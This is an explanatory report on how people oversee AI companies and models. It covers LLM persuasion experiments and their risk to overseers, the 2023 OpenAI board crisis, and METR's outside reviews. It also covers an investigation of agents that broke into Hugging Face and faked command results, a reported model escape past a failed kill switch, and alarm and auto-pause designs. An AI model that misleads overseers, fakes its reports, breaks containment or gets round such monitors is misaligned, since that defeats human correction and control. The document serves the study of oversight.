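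In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that a chatbot he was testing was sentient. Google had assigned him to check whether the experimental chatbot, LaMDA, produced discriminatory or hateful language, and he came to this view after long conversations with it about its rights and feelings. He said LaMDA had also changed his opinion about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He tried to get it a lawyer and took his concerns outside the company. Google said the evidence did not support his claims, put him on leave in June and dismissed him in July.

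Nobody can reliably test whether a machine is conscious, but Lemoine's evidence that LaMDA was conscious was weak even if he was right. LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and would have produced moving statements about its inner life whether or not it had one. Lemoine found these statements convincing even though he knew how such systems worked.

He was also one of many people who tested LaMDA, and the public heard about him because his reaction was unusual. A company with 1,000 testers should expect some rare reactions even if each tester is very unlikely to have one. This is a minor problem if a release needs several people's agreement, but a serious one if a single tester can approve the release or hand over access.

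### Language models against human persuaders

Recent experiments are larger and assign people at random. In one published in 2025 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people had short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those details, it had no clear advantage.

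Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an experiment closer to oversight, because the questions had right answers. More than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz in which quiz takers could earn money for accuracy. Some quiz takers talked to a persuader, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for success or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the approximate change in accuracy compared with quiz takers who had no persuader.

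| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | +8 points | −8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12 points | −15 points |

The model was better than people at both helping and misleading, with a larger advantage at misleading. Its influence declined as the quiz went on, which suggests that some people became warier. Overseers who work with a model every day might also become warier, unless it is right so often that they have little reason to.

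Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Conversations that contained more factual claims persuaded people more. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An overseer who treats many specific facts as a sign of reliability may therefore be trusting the same feature that makes a misleading answer persuasive.

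In a 2026 experiment with 2,724 Americans, Thomas Costello and colleagues had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. The model increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theory. Its persuasiveness therefore depended partly on the evidence it presented, but participants could not reliably tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation.

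By December 2026, all of these models were well behind the best commercial ones. The experiments also tested them against ordinary people, not trial lawyers or experienced negotiators. The results are good evidence that a model can out-argue an average person in a short exchange, and they probably understate how well a current model could persuade if instructed to.

### From political opinions to safety decisions

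Most of these studies measured loosely held opinions. In another December 2025 study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Few of them would have changed their vote. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a model cheated on a test would hardly notice a shift of that size.

A small shift in an overseer's estimate matters much more when the decision is close. Suppose a safety adviser must recommend stronger safeguards if a model has more than a 50% chance of having crossed a threshold, and puts that chance at 52%. A four-point drop, to 48%, reverses the recommendation. Disputes about thresholds tend to involve close cases because obvious ones need little discussion.

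Trained overseers have some protection against persuasion that voters and quiz-takers lack. They can look at logs, rerun a test or ask a colleague, whereas voters often have nothing comparable to check. Overseers also know that the model may be wrong, and they may have to explain their decision later.

But overseers also have reasons to trust the model that a stranger in an experiment does not have. It has usually been right before, it may know the code better than they do, and checking takes time. Professional knowledge and training in AI did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from the planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. However, the doctors were not asked for a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so the experiment measured how bad advice shapes a judgement but could not show whether it can overturn one already made.

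Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined how management consultants checked GPT-4's answers to a business problem. When consultants questioned an answer, the model often produced more analysis and a more elaborate defence of its conclusion. An overseer who checks a model's work by asking it to justify itself may therefore get a reply that makes a wrong answer look stronger. The study described these exchanges but did not measure how often they led a consultant to drop a correct objection.

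### Telling good reasons from giving way

Overseers need to be able to change their minds, because first impressions are often wrong. Counting how often they give in to an argument therefore reveals little. Suppose two teams each make 200 judgements, 150 of them correct, and a model then argues against every one. If each team gives in 50 times, one may have abandoned all its errors while the other abandoned 50 correct judgements.

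| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements abandoned | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong judgements corrected | 30 | 30 |
| Correct judgements at the end | 165 | 120 |

Team A changed its mind 45 times and became more accurate. Team B corrected as many mistakes as Team A but abandoned many more correct judgements, so it ended with fewer correct judgements than it started with.

More generally, let p be the share of judgements that are correct at first, a the chance that an overseer abandons a correct one, and b the chance that they correct a wrong one. Hearing the opposing argument helps only if

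(1 − p) × b > p × a

Both teams are initially right 75% of the time (p = 0.75), and the argument corrects 60% of their wrong judgements (b = 0.6), so it improves their accuracy if they abandon fewer than 20% of their correct ones. If they were initially right 90% of the time, that limit would fall to about 7%. Skilled overseers therefore have more to lose from a persuasive opponent, because more of their judgements are correct.

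It also matters why an overseer changes their judgement, and two of the possible reasons can be tested. An adviser who gives way to a senior colleague, but would have rejected the same argument from a junior one, was persuaded partly by rank. A reviewer who changes a verdict just because somebody asks "are you sure?" has done so without hearing any argument.

To test them, researchers would recruit people who already do this work, such as evaluators and on-call responders, and give them realistic case files. In half of the files the model really would have done something dangerous. Each participant would privately record a verdict, a confidence level and the reasons. The researchers would then randomly assign each case to one of several follow-ups:

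- the participant rereads the file alone
- somebody asks whether they are sure, without giving an argument
- a colleague argues for the opposite verdict
- a senior manager makes the same argument in the same words
- a language model argues for the opposite verdict.

Some of the arguments would contain relevant new evidence, and others only rhetoric or invented facts. Participants would then record a second verdict. Verdicts given after rereading alone would provide the baseline, since some people change their minds without outside influence.

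A test of moderate size could be enough. Suppose overseers abandon 10% of their correct verdicts after only rereading the material, and 25% after reading a bad argument from a model. Researchers would need about 100 correct first verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by a standard calculation. In practice they would need somewhat more, because verdicts from the same person tend to be similar.

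A laboratory version would still lack a launch date and a manager who controls the participant's pay. Companies could fill part of this gap by changing how they follow up on their own surveys. Anthropic could have contacted all 16 employees in February, through someone who had not seen their first answers. If employees with reassuring answers had changed them as readily as those with alarming ones, the changes would have shown mainly that the question was unclear. If only the alarming answers had changed, the company would have had to find out whether the explanation or the conversation was the cause.

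## Whether boards, dissenting staff and outside assessors hold out

Someone who is alone in doubting a model's safety can be persuaded to drop the objection, but boards, groups of staff and outside assessors are supposed to be harder to sway. A nonprofit board can dismiss a chief executive who puts profit before its mission, but it relies on executives for information. Safety researchers can object together or resign in public, though the company pays them. Outside assessors do not work for the company, though they can examine only what it shows them. When these groups have clashed with a leading AI company, those dependencies have often mattered more than anyone's courage.

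### Five days in November 2023

When Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018, she believed its nonprofit structure would help it resist investors. The board controlled the company, and investors in the commercial arm had no vote on the board. At the trial of a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, she later testified that this worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). They did not always do so. Her fellow director Helen Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026).

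By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. Sutskever told the outside directors that Altman was dishonest, and at their request he wrote a 52-page memo with screenshots that came mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He testified in October 2025 that he hid these discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

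On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day. McCauley testified that the directors then heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

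On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices. Investors pressed the directors to bring him back. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

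The directors also considered merging with Anthropic. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited by the idea at first, but the talks soon collapsed. As he remembered it, Toner suggested the merger. She has publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and disputes Sutskever's claim that other directors supported the plan.

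On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati also wanted him back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes a text exchange from the crisis in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

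On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign, and warning that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Many had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

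The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation into what had happened.

### Why the directors lost

OpenAI's directors resisted for longer than the managers at Thiokol, who reversed their advice on the Challenger launch within about half an hour. The directors held out for more than four days, hired a second replacement for Altman and obtained an investigation before three of them left the board. They gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

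OpenAI's directors explained their dismissal of Altman badly. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A law firm that investigated for the new board found in March 2024, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

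Former directors later testified that they had removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told the same court that he believed he was trustworthy. Murati supported part of the directors' account even though she had wanted Altman back. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

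One accusation in Sutskever's memo bore directly on safety. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo through an internal safety review. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers hired, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping such a review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But the directors could hardly make public an accusation they had not checked, and asking around to check it would have alerted Altman.

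A fuller explanation might still have failed, since Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone and both signed the letter. The company's survival mattered a great deal to Sutskever, at least. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

Microsoft's offer mattered more than the quality of the explanation. The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, and nobody could vote them off the board, but they could not make the staff stay. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so if the staff had left, much the same work could have continued at a company the nonprofit did not control. Destroying OpenAI would have served Toner's purpose only if the work had also stopped or slowed. Shivon Zilis, a former director, told the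 court that Nadella's remark at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them" had terrified her.

Most likely, the directors were outmatched and their poor explanation made their position worse by helping to turn the staff against them. Microsoft's offer then gave the staff a threat that the directors could not withstand. If the directors had given Murati a process she could defend, she might have stayed on their side and some employees might have hesitated. But they would still have needed a response to Microsoft's offer, and there is no sign that they had prepared one.

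All this testimony came years later, from people defending their reputations. The trial did not settle who was right about the dismissal, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's charitable mission. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims.

### The powers of the committee and the trust

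Since September 2024, some of OpenAI's directors have had a less drastic power. As members of its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, they can delay a release. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The change made it easier to raise money and, later, to sell shares to the public. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

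The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions in return for not opposing the change. The committee stayed with the Foundation, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own rules would allow it. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The company may therefore soon have public shareholders who dislike delays.

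In 2023, the directors' only forceful way to object to Altman's conduct was to dismiss him, which threatened everybody's job and shares. A committee's power to delay a model by a month is easier to use, because a delay harms staff much less and few would resign over it. However, the committee still learns about models mainly from the people who want to release them, the same weakness McCauley described in the old board.

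Under a plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its board. That would let them change who runs the company, but too slowly to do much about a release due next week. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the trust also gained powers in 2026 over outside reviews and certain risk decisions.

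The 2023 plan also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Owners could use such a clause to fix a badly designed trust, or to stop the trust from obstructing them. The clause matters more once a company is listed, because shares can pass to investors who never chose the arrangement.

Neither body is publicly known to have stopped a release. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. When Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, the trust had the right to request an outside review but had not used it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who suggested on thezvi that it do so next time. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, according to its list of publications, but the reviews appeared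 about ten and twelve weeks after the report.

A lack of known vetoes does not prove that the committee is weak, because executives who expect it to block a model may fix the model first or never ask for approval. But a committee that approves everything would look the same from outside. The committee could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it demanded further safeguards, without naming the models.

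### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's staff overruled the board in 2023 because nearly all of them acted together. Safety researchers who object to a decision are usually few, and the company can do without any one of them.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, but did not say what information was involved. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), published on October 1 and very probably about the same people, quotes a spokesperson as saying that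 they had gone "outside established company procedures".

The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

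Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and a researcher with good motives can break a sensible rule. But a company can also enforce a rule strictly against people who annoy it and overlook the same conduct in others. To find out which happened here, someone independent would need to read the messages and the policy, and check how OpenAI had treated employees who shared similar information with a customer or business partner.

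The three researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because other employees cannot see the evidence. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. There is then a 97% chance that at least one of them reports it. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. If only two people know about the problem, the same cut lowers the chance of a report from 51% to about 10%. Secrecy about the most advanced models therefore makes a company more vulnerable to fear among its staff, because fewer people can report each problem.

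### Reorganisations and resignations

A company can also weaken dissent by changing whom safety staff report to, without punishing anybody. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less power to delay that division's products.

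Soon afterwards, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. TNW repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided this work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

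The label matters less than whether anyone has a complete view of the risks and can object to a release. A central team can do this, but engineers elsewhere may ignore its warnings. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may be harder to ignore, but they also share the engineers' deadlines. The early evidence does not support the most pessimistic reading. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, after the reported change, and in September Jain publicly explained why the company was holding back Astra's successor.

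OpenAI's longer record is less reassuring. In May 2024, the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had promised 20% of its computing power. It closed the AGI Readiness team that October and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

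Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises. The letter is evidence that an experienced insider felt these pressures, but his concerns went well beyond AI, and the reported passages do not describe a particular warning that Anthropic ignored.

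A resignation can draw public attention to a problem, but it also removes a dissenter. In February 2026, five of the 16 Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 initially gave an alarming answer. If three of those five had resigned beforehand, the share of alarming answers would have been two in 13, or 15% instead of 31%, for the same model. A company that loses its most worried employees may sincerely believe that its staff have become less worried.

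Mills reports that by November 2026 many employees who had stayed at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources were anonymous and not a random sample, so it is unclear from the report how common these views are. If they are as common as it suggests, the staff have more power than they have used, since OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave together.

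### A comparison from Boeing

Aircraft manufacturing is one of the few industries with figures on how safety staff feel about working for the company they check. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of the inspection of new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the regulator's behalf while the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who did this work. Of those who responded, 39% reported potential "undue pressure", meaning pressure that might interfere with their independent judgement, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Regulators were still assessing the Boeing 737 MAX at the time. Two crashes of that model killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated the aircraft and published the survey figures in 2020.

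The survey shows that a formal duty to the regulator did not protect employees from feeling pressure. It measured only their perceptions, so it does not establish that 39% of them gave in or that pressure caused the crashes. The 29% figure points to a weakness in complaint systems, because a company that counted only formal reports would have missed people who were afraid to make one.

Evaluators at AI companies are in a similar position, except that most have no regulator. Their employers could ask them Boeing's two questions every year, through an outside body that keeps individual answers secret, and publish the overall results. A sudden rise in the figures in the months before a launch would be more informative than a resignation letter.

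### The terms on which METR works

METR's work in 2026 shows what AI companies may ask for in return for letting outside assessors in.

METR began its official review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on March 6. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. Anthropic could remove sensitive information under their confidentiality agreement, and could also veto publication because the review process was still a pilot. METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing, and the review appeared on May 8.

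The veto was less powerful than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. But readers could not tell if METR had softened or left out a criticism because it feared a veto. METR says it wants to move towards agreements that let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

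METR did publish serious criticism. It faulted the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had considered only AI that could automate research completely. It argued that progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. METR also published two versions of the review, one covering the Risk Report as it stood and another allowing for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see both the original errors and the improved argument.

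Opus 4.6 was already public when METR began its review, and by the time the review ended, METR had to point out that its conclusions did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. An assessor who starts after a model's release can correct the record and improve the next report, but cannot prevent that release.

### Six days at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI controlled both what the assessors could ask and what they could publish. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The assessors were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August when they found gaps in the data, for a total of six days on site.

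The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be covered, from June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records dated from July 7 or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives that shorter period as the one the investigators were asked to examine.

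The agreed questions covered the agents, not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would help. According to a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. The public account of why staff let the test continue therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

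More access improved the investigators' findings. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records, some of them duplicates, found with a broader search. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of a project, as they had thought. They revised and greatly expanded their report, and praised OpenAI for its openness.

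The investigators also had far more material than they could read. Agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and many records were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and showed poor judgement, but could check only part of its work. Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had faked the results of commands in at least 7% of the records. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

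OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. A private version included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

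Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their factual claims. The report's findings therefore deserve more trust than its tone, including its praise for OpenAI. The admission also suggests that an assessor can be under pressure even if it refuses payment, because its future work depends on companies giving it access.

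### The access METR asks for

METR published its proposals for such investigations the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. The Decoder lists the access METR wants, and the table compares this with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR asks for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers |
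| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the agreed questions did not cover training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site over about three weeks |

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and observe whether the bad behaviour disappears. These experiments would be expensive, but they could show why a model misbehaved, which records of the attack alone cannot do.

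Companies can reasonably object to opening up this far, because an assessor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, but the developer can then decide when the visit ends.

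Assessors also need staff who will speak freely. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had compiled its data and to point out what was missing. If Korbak is right about why he lost his job, the next researcher who talks to METR may volunteer less. OpenAI could make that less likely by stating in writing what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish them for saying it.

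An investigation with all the access on METR's list could still miss the human decisions, because METR's proposals focus on why the models misbehaved. An investigator would also need permission to question employees about both their own choices and the agents'.

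## Which institutional designs change what people do

A company can improve oversight by redesigning the overseer's job. For example, it can decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers an alarm, who pays an inspector, and whether junior staff hear the boss's opinion before giving their own. Six designs of this kind have a track record, mostly in factories, hospitals and aviation. Some help people notice a danger, some help them stick to their judgement about it, and some help them act on it.

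### Halting unless somebody decides to continue

A responder who is unsure about an alarm may let the test run because only stopping it requires a decision. A default-to-stop rule reverses this by halting activity unless someone decides it may continue. The rule is a form of pre-commitment that a machine can carry out, even if the responder is asleep or afraid of annoying a colleague.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced an alarm procedure in which small detectors read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity.

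An hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, even if everyone does what OpenAI hopes. That delay would have been short enough in July, when agents reached the internet three days before they began breaking into Hugging Face, but it may be too long for a more capable model.

The procedure also depends on somebody answering the page. When OpenAI published its technical report in August, it was still building a system to end a test automatically if paged staff did not respond "within a short period of time". The training guidelines that OpenAI published on September 28 require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline, according to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time. Acknowledging an alert is easier than judging it,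 and someone who acknowledges one and goes back to sleep without assessing it may have cancelled the automatic pause. Training would then continue until a person decided to stop it.

The 30-minute rule might not have changed the June 27 decision. The responders had traced the alarm to a hacking test, so they could have cleared it as a "false positive" and let the test continue, if that term can include real activity with a known explanation. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary. Such a list would have been more useful that day, because the responders had found the agents' message board.

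Good evidence shows that defaults influence people, but it comes from decisions outside AI oversight. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if they had to act to avoid it. Many of the studies concerned consumer or health choices, where no one's experiment was at stake.

Toyota's assembly lines are a closer parallel. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and if the leader doesn't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. Stops are short and routine, so causing one takes little courage. An AI company could copy this by making tests easy to pause and resume without losing work.

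Automatic stops can fail. Some trains have a pedal that the driver must hold in position, so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position. The train derailed and seven people died, including the driver. A guard on board could have applied the emergency brake but didn't. In AI, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20 and that the company's kill switch failed.

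False alarms also threaten the system, because staff who lose too much work to them will look for ways to disable it. Suppose a company has 100 top-priority alerts in a year and five are real. If responders can clear 80 of the 95 false alerts within half an hour, the rule causes 15 unnecessary pauses. That is a small loss if each pause lasts an afternoon, but a research team may resist if each lasts a week.

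### Choosing and paying the auditor

An assessor who depends on a company for fees or access has a reason to soften a report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) presents the best evidence on how to counter this, from a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors could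 not have been taking all the required measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
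- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not expect the checks. The table shows how many readings for particles in boiler smoke fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

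| | Auditors' readings | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have made up figures that would satisfy the law without attracting attention. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the checks put the share at 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at the plants under the new one. This suggests the same people behaved differently when the incentives changed.

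About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1%.

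The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would be worth money even with some checks.

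An AI version would need a body that collects money from developers, assigns assessors to them and has a second team repeat some of the work. Arrangements so far are only partly similar, since even METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI for access. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* links to a later report that OpenAI had reached a safety agreement with four firms and set out plans for external evaluators.

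Random assignment works better when there are many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and several developers may depend on the same tester. A report linked by ITPro traces incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to errors in one outside firm's test settings.

Pay for accuracy would be even harder to copy. A second engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous an AI model is even if they get the same test results. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might try to guess each other's conclusions instead of forming their own.

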